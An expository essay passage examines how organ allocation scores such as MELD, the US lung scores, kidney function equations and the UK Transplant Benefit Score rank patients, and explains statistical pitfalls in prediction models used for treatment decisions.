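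The best argument for exceptions is that it is better to correct a known error in the score, under supervision, than to leave it. Exceptions still need rules. Cancer patients must wait six months after their first approved request before they get extra points. In June 2025, the liver committee discussed counting the six months from diagnosis instead, which would help patients whose doctors had referred them late. Some members worried that hospitals would game that rule.

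Treatment can also make a score misleading. Terlipressin is a drug for kidney failure in people with severe liver disease. When it works, creatinine falls and so does the MELD score, so a patient can lose priority while the liver is as diseased as before. To address this, the committee has proposed requiring new blood tests every 14 days instead of every 7 for adults who score 25 or more. That would reduce the penalty for taking the drug but leave some scores out of date for longer.

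### Survival after the transplant

MELD does not account for what happens after the operation, so a patient with a high score can get a liver ahead of someone who would live much longer with it. In the earlier example, Anna would get the liver ahead of Ben for this reason.

Supporters reply that a transplant team has already judged that every patient on the list should have a transplant. They can also point out that in the first year after the United States adopted MELD, fewer patients died waiting, and early survival after transplant did not change. This is good evidence that giving priority to urgent patients did not ruin results overall, but weaker evidence about the very sickest recipients, since poor results in a small group might barely change the average.

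Allocating organs by urgency only partly avoids judging people's later lives. A service that ignores survival after transplant is making a value judgment that ten extra years for one patient should count no more than one extra year for another, though that may be the fairer choice.

### What waiting-list records leave out

An urgency score should predict a patient's risk of dying without a transplant. This risk is hard to estimate because the sickest patients are the most likely to get a transplant, and once they do, nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it.

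Suppose 100 patients have high scores, and 60 of them would die within three months without a transplant. Surgeons operate at once on 50 of the 100, including 40 of those who would have died. Of the 50 still waiting, 20 die. Researchers who leave out the transplant recipients will calculate a risk of 20/50, or 40%. If they count the recipients as survivors of the waiting list, they will calculate 20/100, or 20%. The true risk without a transplant is 60%. Both methods would be nearly right for patients with low scores, who rarely get a quick transplant, so they understate the difference in risk between the two groups.

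One defence of MELD is that allocation uses only the order of the scores, so very sick patients can still come first even if the records understate the risk for all of them. But the order can be wrong if the old rules favoured one group over another that was equally sick. The favoured patients got transplants early, so few of them died waiting and their condition looks safer than it is, much as asthma seemed to protect patients with pneumonia. Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, if the records include the factors that determined who got a transplant.

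Dale and colleagues report that MELD and its sodium version became less accurate as the common causes of liver failure changed. *MELD 3.i* (2025) proposes a method for updating the formula regularly. Its first update, MELD 3.1, predicted death within 90 days better than MELD 3.0, particularly for women.

### How lung allocation combines urgency and survival

Since 2005, US lung allocation has considered survival after transplant as well as urgency. That year, the Lung Allocation Score replaced a system based on waiting time. The score used predictions of how many days a patient would live during the next year without a transplant and during the first year after one.

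Lung Allocation Score = 100 × (T − 2W + 730) / 1,095

T − 2W is the benefit of a transplant, T − W, minus W again to account for urgency. Suppose one patient would live 50 days without a transplant and 200 with one, while another would live 150 days without and 330 with. The second patient gains more, 180 days compared with 150, but the first ranks higher, with a score of 76 to 69, because W counts twice.

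Dale and colleagues cite a comparison of 2004 with 2007 in which deaths on the lung waiting list fell by 31% and the median wait dropped from almost three years to less than 141 days. The number of people on the list also fell by 54%, probably partly because fewer patients joined early once doing so no longer gave them priority.

The Composite Allocation Score replaced the Lung Allocation Score in 2023. It gives equal weight to survival without a transplant and survival after one, and it predicts survival after a transplant over five years instead of one. It also includes factors unrelated to either prediction. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the original weights and those that replaced them in 2026.

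| Component | Weight from 2023 | Weight from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival over five years after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Difficulty of finding a match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15% | 14.2% |
| Priority for children and for past living donors | 25% | 23.6% |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10% | 15% |

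Early studies of the 2023 score found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival, according to *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*. Patients with blood type O and those with many antibodies remained at a disadvantage.

The 2026 change could matter a great deal to a very sick patient far from the donor. If two candidates differ only in urgency and ease of delivery, and the nearer one gets every delivery point while the distant one gets none, the distant one needs a lead in urgency to match the other's score. Under the old weights, that lead was 10 points out of a possible 25, or 40% of the scale. Under the new weights, it is 15 points out of 23.6, or 64%.

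### How a race term delayed Black patients' kidney transplants

Creatinine caused another unfairness in kidney allocation, where time on the waiting list counts heavily. In the United States, an adult's waiting time begins when they start dialysis, or earlier if their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres of blood filtered per minute or below. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, age and sex, and for years they also used race. The two common equations multiplied the result by about 1.16 or 1.21 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured kidney function, on average, than others with the same creatinine.

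The multiplier made some Black patients appear too healthy to start building up waiting time. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient have the same age, sex and creatinine, and the equation without race gives each of them 18. The white patient could start building up waiting time immediately. The Black patient's estimate would be 18 × 1.16, or about 21, which is too high, so that patient would have to wait until the estimate without race fell to about 17.2. If both patients' kidney function declines by 3 points a year, the Black patient would start about 11 months later than the white patient, or about 14 months later with the larger multiplier.

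OPTN required race-neutral estimates of kidney function from 27 July 2022. OPTN's *Policies* records that, from 5 January 2023, Black candidates could recover the waiting time they had lost. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had received a correction, averaging two years, according to UNOS figures published by the Associated Press. OPTN added requirements for monitoring the corrections in September 2025. The corrections cannot help patients who died before the rule changed, or whose doctors never referred them because their kidney function looked too good.

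The index that OPTN uses to grade donated kidneys had a separate race term. It raised the estimated risk of failure by about 20% if the donor was Black, which led hospitals to discard more of these kidneys. Dale and colleagues cite an analysis of 66,987 transplants in which removing the term lowered the index's AUC only from 0.640 to 0.639. OPTN dropped race from the index in October 2024.

### US policy in late 2026

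MELD 3.0 remains the US score for liver patients aged 12 and over. OPTN's *Current policy & guidance* explains that a liver generally goes first to the most urgent candidates at hospitals within a certain radius of the donor.

OPTN had planned to allocate livers by a composite score like the one for lungs, but the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, ordered a pause in that work in 2025. The liver committee turned to smaller changes within the MELD system, including the new blood-test schedule and a finer ranking of liver-cancer patients (OPTN, 2025). In January 2026, the executive committee's agenda included a vote on whether to begin developing a proposal called "Optimizing Liver Allocation" (OPTN, 2026).

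The lung weights changed because organs were increasingly going to patients out of order. In 2024, organ recovery organisations skipped patients on the ranked list in 19% of deceased-donor transplants across all organs, about six times as often as a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. HRSA linked part of the rise to the 2023 lung score. Giving more weight to distance was meant to make lungs easier to place and the official order easier to follow.

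The evidence for the change was thin. By November 2025 the practice was already declining, and for lungs it was close to its pre-2023 level. The lung committee had little time for modelling, but found that deaths on the waiting list rose if ease of delivery was given a weight above 15%. All its members were uncomfortable with changing the score then, but they voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that 15% was the most responsible choice if the board insisted on acting. The board adopted it as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025).

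The new weights were in force by May 2026, and public comment closed on 3 July, according to HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, and other organisations campaigned for OPTN to reassess the policy and complete the missing modelling. The emergency measure expires around spring 2027, twelve months after it took effect, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

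## The case for giving organs to those who gain most, tested in the UK liver scheme

Ranking by urgency can give a liver to someone who will not live long with it. *Benefit in liver transplantation* reports that after Germany adopted MELD in 2006, the average score of patients who received a liver through ordinary allocation rose from 25 to 34. Patients who score above 30 tend to die sooner after the operation, and survival after transplant fell across the country, though other changes in those years may have contributed. The fall led German specialists to ask whether allocation should consider a patient's expected gain as well as urgency.

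The argument for ranking by gain starts with the shortage of livers. NHS Blood and Transplant counted 781 people on the UK liver list in its annual report for 2024/25. If a year of life is worth the same whoever lives it, each liver does the most good when it goes to the patient whose life it extends the most. The earlier example of Anna and Ben showed how ranking by gain differs from ranking by urgency. The next example uses three more invented patients to introduce another rule, ranking by survival after transplant, which specialists call utility.

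| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with this liver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Grace | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Hugo | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Farid would receive the liver under a rule based on urgency, Grace under one based on benefit, and Hugo under one based on utility, even though Hugo would live almost as long without it.

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explained the objections when it helped consult patients about the UK scheme. The sickest patients may lose out, as Farid does here, and benefit is the hardest of the three goals to check because it is the difference between two forecasts and is affected by the errors in both. If each forecast is typically off by 200 days and the errors are unrelated, the difference is typically off by about 280 days (the square root of 200² + 200²).

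A benefit score also compares getting the offered liver with never getting a transplant, although a patient who misses one liver often gets another later. For a stable patient, missing out means a longer wait, which the score does not measure.

### How the UK came to choose benefit

In November 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group to compare ways of offering livers to adults who did not need an emergency transplant. The group wanted the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes survival from that day as the UK's test of success for any national scheme. Survival measured from the transplant leaves out patients who die waiting, so it would be excellent in a service that operated only on its healthiest patients, even if everyone else died on the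 list.

Allen and colleagues built two models from the UK's transplant records. M1 predicts survival on the waiting list, and M2 predicts survival after a transplant. They then took patients whose records they had not used to build the models and simulated who would have received each liver under three rules: M1 alone, M2 alone, and a score that combined the two. They compared deaths on the list and total years of life under each rule, and also compared the simulations with what had really happened, and found that the combined score performed best.

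Simulations of this kind must estimate how long patients would have lived with livers they never received, so their results depend on the quality of the models. The working group recommended ranking by benefit in November 2014, and the National Liver Offering Scheme began on 20 March 2018. Allen and colleagues believe it was the first scheme anywhere to offer organs according to a statistical prediction of transplant benefit.

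### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

The score ranks only some patients. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's policy, a liver from an adult brain-death donor goes first to patients with sudden liver failure and to several other priority groups, such as people who need more than one organ. If none of them takes it, a computer picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90% chance of picking the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, where patients are ranked by the score, and a 10% chance of picking the list for "variant syndromes", where they are ranked by waiting time. Variant syndromes are liver problems that require a transplant but usually have a lower priority.

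Patients on the main list need a compatible blood group and a weight within 20 kg of the donor's. The computer then does the following for each remaining patient.

1. It collects facts about the patient and the donor. When the scheme began there were 21 about the patient and 7 about the donor, as BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported. They include the patient's age, disease and blood results, and the donor's age, cause of death and diabetes.
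2. It uses M1 to predict how many of the next five years the patient would live without a transplant.
3. It uses M2 to predict how many of those five years the patient would live with this liver.
4. It subtracts the first figure from the second. The result, in days, is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the highest score gets the first offer.

M1 and M2 each have two versions, one for patients with liver cancer and one for patients without it. All four start from a baseline curve, which gives the share of typical patients still alive at each time, and adjust it for the individual. Cox regression, the standard method, combines the patient's characteristics into one multiplier of the risk of death. If 90% of typical patients survive a year, a patient with twice the risk has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of surviving the year.

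The expected time alive within five years is the area under this curve. Adding up the average share alive during each year gives a good approximation, as in this example for another invented patient.

| Year | Average chance of being alive without a transplant | Average chance of being alive with this liver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 94% |
| 2 | 25% | 91% |
| 3 | 12% | 89% |
| 4 | 6% | 87% |
| 5 | 3% | 85% |
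| **Expected years alive** | **1.01** | **4.46** |

The patient gains 3.45 years, which gives a score of about 1,259. The maximum score is about 1,825, because the score counts only the first five years.

The score changes with every donor and every new blood test, so it depends on hospitals sending regular updates, as NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) explains. The score is measured in days, and the computer calculates it to five decimal places to avoid ties. The fifth decimal place represents less than a second, which is far more precise than any forecast of survival.

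### Deaths and survival since 2018

Allen and colleagues found that, in the scheme's first two years, significantly fewer patients died on the waiting list than before the change, and patients survived significantly longer from the day of listing. Survival after transplant did not get worse.

The longer-term evidence is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, covers adults who joined the waiting list as non-emergencies. For each yearly group, it gives the share who died waiting or came off the list because their condition had worsened.

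| Died or came off the list because they got worse | Yearly groups before the scheme | Yearly groups under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years of joining | 12–14% | 9–14% |

In some years the scheme's patients did much better than earlier patients, and in at least one they did slightly worse. One-year survival after transplant did not differ significantly between the periods. That is reassuring, because giving livers to sicker people might have lowered it, but the records also show no improvement in the outcome that M2 was meant to add to the ranking.

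Interruptions to the scheme make the trend harder to interpret. From 27 March to 9 July 2020, surgeons could give a liver to any urgent patient, instead of the one selected using the score, because of covid-19. The following winter, four transplant centres temporarily closed to adults, and non-urgent patients came off the active list until April 2021.

The scheme also had a software failure, which began on 11 September 2019 when NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes and unintentionally changed the liver scheme too. This untested change affected how many patients appeared as named candidates when the computer matched a liver, and it stayed in place for eight days. Checking the liver models would not have prevented it, because it came from an update to other schemes.

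The score has less influence than its place in the rules suggests. Outside the covid-19 suspension, 4,419 livers reached the list it ranks, and surgeons accepted and transplanted 2,389 of them into the patients named in the offers. One patient had 34 named offers. The 2,389 transplants were roughly 36% of the 6,623 from deceased donors in the scheme's first 90 months. The rest used livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, or livers that went to priority groups, variant-syndrome patients, or whichever centre would take them after every named patient's team had declined.

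The share may shrink further. Across all organs, the number of brain-death donors, whose livers the score covers, fell from 785 in 2021/22 to 636 in 2025/26, while the number of donors after circulatory death rose from 612 to 793 (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data*, 2026).

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot separate

The score was only one of the changes made on 20 March 2018. Livers that had gone first to a local centre now went to a national list, and patients were selected by computer instead of by the centre. Either of these changes could reduce deaths even without the score.

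Suppose the north has ten dangerously ill patients and five livers this month, while the south has five such patients and ten livers. If each region treats its sickest patients first, five dangerously ill people in the north go without, and five livers in the south go to people who could have waited. With a national list, all fifteen would get a liver even if patients were still ranked by the old measure of severity, so deaths would fall without any prediction of benefit.

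Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, suspect that something like this happened. They suggest that the scheme saved lives because it gave livers to very ill patients in regions that had been short of them, or because M1 measures need better than the old score did. They doubt that predicting survival after transplant contributed much. M2 predicts that most groups of patients will live for about 4.5 of the next five years, which varies too little between groups to change their order much.

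US data also suggest that survival without a liver transplant is easier to predict than survival after one. Goudsmit, Tushuizen and colleagues (2023), in *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, built a similar pair of models from American records. Their waiting-list model predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.86. Their post-transplant model had an AUC of only 0.62, not far above chance, although its predicted risks matched the observed ones well.

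Allen and colleagues' simulation comes closer to isolating the effect of the score, because it compared ranking rules on the same patients. The authorities could also have helped separate this effect from that of national sharing by introducing sharing with the old score first and switching to the new score later. The UK's results support the changes as a whole, but they are weak evidence that ranking by benefit does better than ranking by urgency on the same national list.

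### Why patients with cancer rarely came first

In the first three years, excluding the covid-19 suspension, the score rarely allocated a liver to a patient with liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, traced this to M1. If two patients were alike in everything else, M1 predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. This reduced the predicted gain from a transplant, so a cancer diagnosis moved a patient down the list.

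This probably happened because researchers had fitted one version of M1 to patients with cancer and another to patients without it. The cancer patients in the records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each version could describe its own group well, but no model included both kinds of patient, so nobody had estimated the effect of cancer itself. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the error was hard to see in either formula. It showed up only when someone entered the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without.

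Raj and colleagues defended the scheme in a reply in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues argued that younger patients with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also said that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list.

Goudsmit and colleagues' results help to settle how far each side is right. Goudsmit and colleagues modelled waiting-list patients with and without cancer together, used repeated test results, and corrected for the sickest patients receiving transplants early. They then estimated the years of life gained in the five years after a transplant. The cancer figures below are for tumours within the usual size limits for a transplant.

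| MELD or MELD-Na score at transplant | Years gained, no cancer | Years gained, liver cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 6–9 | −0.12 | 0.39 |
| 14–17 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| 22–25 | 2.20 | 2.37 |
| 35–40 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
| **All transplant recipients** | **2.30** | **1.19** |

At the same low or middling score, a patient with cancer gains more from a transplant than one without it, because the cancer shortens life on the waiting list. The UK model predicted the opposite. On average, though, recipients with cancer gain only about half as much as other recipients, because 62% of them had scores below 14, compared with 7.5% of the others. A correct benefit score would still rank many cancer patients behind people with failing livers, as Raj and colleagues' argument implies, but it would not penalise them for having cancer.

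The exact figures may not apply in Britain, because these patients were American and US rules gave cancer patients transplants unusually early. But the most important finding here, that cancer shortens survival without a transplant, is what any liver specialist would expect.

NHS Blood and Transplant refitted the models on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the scheme began and five months before Attia and colleagues' paper appeared. The refit updated the baseline curves and the weights on the patients' characteristics. The new models for patients without cancer included whether a patient was in hospital, a factor that was statistically significant in the data. Admission alone could therefore change a patient's score. After discussions in two of its committees, NHS Blood and Transplant set that factor to zero on 23 May 2023.

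### Why younger adults score so low

Younger adults waited longer than older ones even under the old system. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 could expect to spend 172 days on the list, about 40 days more than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap between younger and older patients had grown to 156 days, BBC News reported.

To see why, researchers calculated scores for 1,808 people whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. All had chronic liver disease severe enough to qualify for the list. The researchers used each person's real age and blood results, and made up representative values for the other characteristics. UKELD, in the table, is an older British severity score based, like MELD, on blood tests.

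| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD score | 56 | 56 |
| MELD score | 16 | 16 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the usual measures, but the older patients' median score was nearly twice that of the younger patients. Three-quarters of the younger group scored below about 1,095, and three-quarters of the older group scored above about 1,116.

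Younger patients could score high enough to make an offer likely, but many needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease. Some older patients could score that high with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, slightly overstated the problem when he told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

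Nearly all of the gap comes from the forecast without a transplant, which is 598 days shorter for the older group. The forecasts with a transplant differ by only 26 days because they cover only five years, and about 85% of recipients live at least that long. A 30-year-old with a new liver should live many years longer than a 65-year-old, but the extra years fall after the five-year limit and aren't counted.

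Two more invented patients show how much the result depends on how many years of survival are counted. Isla is 30 and would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one. Jim is 65 and would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one.

| Time horizon | Isla's gain | Jim's gain | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 years | 4 years | Jim |
| 10 years | 7 years | 9 years | Jim |
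| 14 years | 11 years | 11 years | Equal |
| 20 years | 17 years | 11 years | Isla |
| Whole life | 27 years | 11 years | Isla |

Isla gains more than twice as much as Jim over a whole life, but half as much over five years. Both calculations measure benefit using the same forecasts. Jim would still gain more than Isla if benefit were counted over ten years.

Real data over a longer period also change the order. Alim, Lawendy and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, matched 18,898 US transplant recipients with the same number of patients who had no transplant and compared their survival over 16 years.

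| Age | Years lived without a transplant | Years lived with one | Gain over 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 7.64 | 12.57 | 4.93 |
| 30–49 | 5.81 | 12.24 | 6.43 |
| 50–69 | 4.81 | 11.11 | 6.30 |
| 70 and over | 2.82 | 6.49 | 3.67 |

Patients aged 30 to 49 gain slightly more than those aged 50 to 69, instead of about half as much, and patients over 70 gain the least. The youngest adults still gain less than the middle groups, partly because they live longest without a transplant and partly because a 16-year limit still excludes any later benefit. The study left out recipients who died within a year of the operation, which makes transplants look better than they are. Matching corrects only for recorded differences.

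The UK model may also exaggerate the effect of age, in which case extending the horizon would not correct M1. In the Edinburgh calculations, older patients live less than a third as long without a transplant as younger patients with equally severe disease. In the US data, the difference between people in their thirties and forties and those in their fifties and sixties is about one-sixth. The two studies cover different patients, age groups and periods, so this comparison does not prove that the model exaggerates the effect of age.

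### Warnings and the case for the defence

A patient group pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan and colleagues quote the group's official feedback, which said that capping survival at five years "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. The group added that the scheme did not account for the larger number of years lost when a young person dies, or for the effect of a long wait on a career or a family.

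The designers chose a five-year horizon because they lacked data for a longer period. That was reasonable for a first version, but the horizon came to determine whose years of life counted, and the 2022 refit did not change it. Narayanan and colleagues say that Allen and colleagues' 2024 paper discusses the five-year limit without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

The scheme's defenders can fairly point out that death rates on the waiting list evened out across ages after 2018, so the livers that moved from younger to older patients went to people who had been dying at a higher rate. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the service must prevent deaths on the list and treat those most in need. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change favouring one group would disadvantage another.

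Both points are fair, but McGowan's supports ranking by urgency. It doesn't justify counting only the first five years in a scheme meant to maximise years of life. A lifetime horizon would have drawbacks too, because it would put most people of Jim's age behind most people of Isla's and rely on forecasts of survival decades ahead, which no one has yet observed with current surgery and drugs.

Younger patients are also harmed in ways that a count of days doesn't measure. The surgeon Nigel Heaton told BBC News that these patients may not die immediately but get worse while they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely. Sarah Meredith, who needed a liver because of a complication of cystic fibrosis, had waited two years by the age of 31. She learned by accident that the score existed, then found that her doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal.

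### The review and what has changed

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme and asked patients for their views. Seven patient organisations replied together in April 2025, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins in early adulthood. The organisations accepted that the scheme had reduced deaths. They wanted the formula to be published and independently reviewed, the weight on age to be reconsidered, and survival beyond five years to count for more, now that more data existed. They also asked whether the 2022 refit had worked for cancer patients.

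Their other main request was for the scheme to count quality of life. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, described more than three years on the list as existing rather than living. Another could barely sleep because of severe itching. Because such symptoms do not predict death, that patient was on the variant-syndrome list and waited two years. A score based only on survival does not count this kind of need, even if its forecasts are accurate.

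The review's draft report proposed a large change of direction. In September 2025, PSC Support's *NLOS* responded to the draft and described its main recommendations:

- a score based on need, which would include quality of life and more clinical factors than UKELD does;
- no use of age as an "unadjusted variable";
- one system for chronic disease, cancer and variant syndromes, with standard extra points for some diagnoses;
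- an appeals process, and a calculator with which people could work out a priority score.

If the final scheme follows the draft, the UK, which pioneered ranking by predicted benefit, will go back to ranking mainly by need, though it will define need more broadly than the risk of death. This would change the ranking less than it seems to, because M2 has little effect on the present order. It would also give up the attempt to count the years a transplant adds, which the five-year score never did well for the young. A longer horizon and a better model of survival after transplant might have preserved that aim, but the reviewers have good reason to doubt it because such models have been inaccurate so far.

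A simpler score will not by itself solve the problem of age. If older patients do die sooner at the same UKELD score, leaving age out will make the forecast of need less accurate for them, and some who would have received a liver under the present rules will die. Keeping age in will leave younger patients with long waits. Narayanan and colleagues prefer either better data or an explicit limit on how far the ages of recipients may depart from what society thinks fair. They dislike simply removing age, but admit that removing it may be easier to defend to the public.

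The review was complete by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is one of the researchers who exposed the cancer anomaly, and Mumford heads the statisticians who support the scheme. A month earlier, those statisticians were still examining how the recommendations would affect patients, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025).

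The Transplant Benefit Score itself has changed less, and the allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still uses it to rank patients. The policy now lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, still including age. PSC Support complained that changes agreed under the existing scheme had not been made after more than five years. Until a new system has proved fair, it wants local centres to keep livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because doctors there can still choose a patient who would be left waiting under the score.

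## The case for predicting the outcome of each treatment option

The UK liver scheme makes two forecasts for each patient, one with the offered liver and one without a transplant. Most prediction models give a single risk, and the doctor has to work out what it means for the treatment decision. In a paper published in final form in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in July 2025, Van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model intended to guide treatment must instead predict the patient's outcome under each option the doctor is considering.

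They accept that a forecast for one option is sometimes enough. If a patient's risk would be low without treatment, the patient may not need it, however well it works. If the outlook is poor even with treatment, that may be reason enough not to treat. But the doctor must know which option the forecast is for. In the earlier example of a group with a 10% risk if treated and a 50% risk if untreated, the model's forecast of 18% was not the risk under either option.

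### What the prediction has to specify

A prediction under intervention is the risk of an outcome among patients with certain characteristics if all of them followed a stated treatment option. Let X stand for the characteristics, Y₁ for the outcome a patient would have with treatment, and Y₀ for the outcome without it. The two predictions are then

risk with treatment = P(Y₁ | X) and risk without treatment = P(Y₀ | X).

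An ordinary model that includes treatment as a predictor estimates P(Y | X, treated), the risk among the people with characteristics X whom doctors chose to treat, rather than P(Y₁ | X), the risk if doctors treated everyone with those characteristics. The two are equal only if the treated and untreated people with the same X did not differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

Developers must also define the treatment option precisely. In a 2024 seminar, van Geloven gave the example of predicting a person's five-year cardiovascular risk if they decide not to use blood pressure drugs, which leaves open whether they could start taking them tomorrow. If the drugs work, someone who declines them today but starts next year has a lower risk than someone who takes none for five years. Developers must also state which patients the prediction is for, when doctors will make it, which outcome it covers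 and over what period. Van Geloven and colleagues call this full description the "prediction estimand" and want developers to give it to the doctors who use the model.

Researchers usually include past treatment as a predictor, keep only the patients who had it (or only those who did not), or ignore it. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that each of these approaches can mislead a doctor who reads the resulting prediction as what would happen to a patient under a particular treatment option.

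### Including treatment as a predictor

The PREDICT equations estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Researchers built them from the records of more than 400,000 primary care patients in New Zealand, and one predictor is whether the person already takes blood pressure drugs. Van Geloven and colleagues' preprint gives the example of a 75-year-old woman who smokes and has a systolic pressure of 120 and a ratio of total to HDL cholesterol of 1.1. Her predicted risk is 11% if she already takes the drugs and 8% if she does not. The published paper uses a more typical cholesterol ratio of 3.5, which gives 15% and 11%.

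If these figures showed the effect of changing treatment, she could lower her risk by stopping her tablets. Confounding probably explains the higher predicted risk with tablets. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises cardiovascular risk and is not one of the predictors. An invented group of 1,000 people, identical in every characteristic that a model records, shows how this can make an effective drug look harmful.

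| Unrecorded history | People | Risk off the drugs | Risk on the drugs | Share taking them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of high blood pressure | 500 | 20% | 15% | 80% |
| None | 500 | 8% | 6% | 20% |

Of the 500 people taking the drugs, 400 have the history, and 66 have an event (60 + 6), or 13.2%. Of the 500 not taking them, only 100 have the history, and 52 have an event (20 + 32), or 10.4%. A model fitted to these records will predict a risk of 13.2% on the drugs and 10.4% off them. But the risk would be 10.5% if everyone took the drugs and 14% if nobody did. The model's figures are correct for the people they describe, so it would pass a calibration check on similar records.

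A further difficulty is that if the woman is on the drugs, they may be the reason her blood pressure is 120, and it would probably rise if she stopped. Changing only the entry for drugs describes a different woman, whose pressure is 120 without them. Blood pressure is a mediator here, a step through which the treatment has its effect. A model that holds a mediator fixed leaves out some of the treatment's effect.

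Adjusting for mediators caused confusion early in the covid-19 pandemic. In *OpenSAFELY*, Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020) linked the primary care records of 17 million adults in England to 10,926 covid-19 deaths. When they adjusted for all their risk factors together, current smokers died of covid-19 at 0.89 times the rate of non-smokers. Van Geloven and colleagues report that policymakers at first took this as evidence that smoking was protective, and that France nearly left smokers out of its policy of shielding vulnerable people.

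Williamson and colleagues had warned against that reading and investigated the result. When they adjusted only for age and sex, smokers had a higher death rate than non-smokers. Also adjusting for chronic respiratory disease lowered the ratio of the two death rates to 0.98. Smoking causes lung disease, so comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs leaves out some of the harm. When they adjusted instead for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, which smoking doesn't cause in the way it causes lung disease, the ratio was 1.07, with a plausible range from 0.98 to 1.18.

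Mediation may not be the whole explanation. A later cohort study, *Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19*, found very similar results in people with and without smoking-related disease. It also found that people recorded as smokers five years earlier had a higher risk of dying from covid-19 but a lower risk of being hospitalised with it. Whatever produced the fully adjusted ratio, it was the wrong figure for deciding whom to shield.

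The choice of which patients to study can also create a false effect. Several models built on people with heart conditions predicted a lower risk of death for obese patients than for thinner ones. Suppose a heart condition has only two causes, obesity and a dangerous gene, and either is enough to produce it. Among 1,000 people, 300 are obese and 100 carry the gene, including 30 of the obese. Then 370 people have the condition. Of these, 300 are obese, and 10% of them carry the gene. The other 70 are not obese, and all of them carry it. If the gene is deadlier than obesity, the thinner patients will die sooner, but they would still carry the gene if they gained weight.

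Statisticians call the heart condition a collider because obesity and the gene both contribute to it. Obesity and the gene are unrelated in the population, but they become related when researchers look only at people with the condition. Van Geloven and colleagues offer this as a likely but unproven explanation of the obesity result. Colliders can also distort predictions about treatment when both the treatment and the patient's other risks affect who is included in the records.

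### Keeping only treated or only untreated patients

Researchers who want to estimate the risk without treatment can't remove the confounding by dropping everyone who was treated. If PREDICT's data had included only people who were not taking blood pressure drugs, the woman with a cholesterol ratio of 3.5 would again have a predicted risk of about 11%, because the figure would come from the same relatively healthy people.

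Dropping people who start treatment later adds a further bias, because the remaining group has too many early deaths. Someone who would have started treatment in the third year but dies in the first stays in the data as an untreated death, while someone who survives to start treatment is removed. Keeping only untreated patients works well when the records date from before the treatment existed, since nobody could have chosen it then.

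Research on ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) typically takes the opposite approach and keeps only treated patients. An ECMO machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when a patient's heart or lungs are failing. It is expensive and complications are common, so doctors want to know which patients should receive it. Pladet, Barten and colleagues (2023), in *Prognostic models for mortality risk in patients requiring ECMO*, found 58 models designed to predict death in these patients. All 58 were built on patients already receiving ECMO, although 11 of the reviewed articles aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

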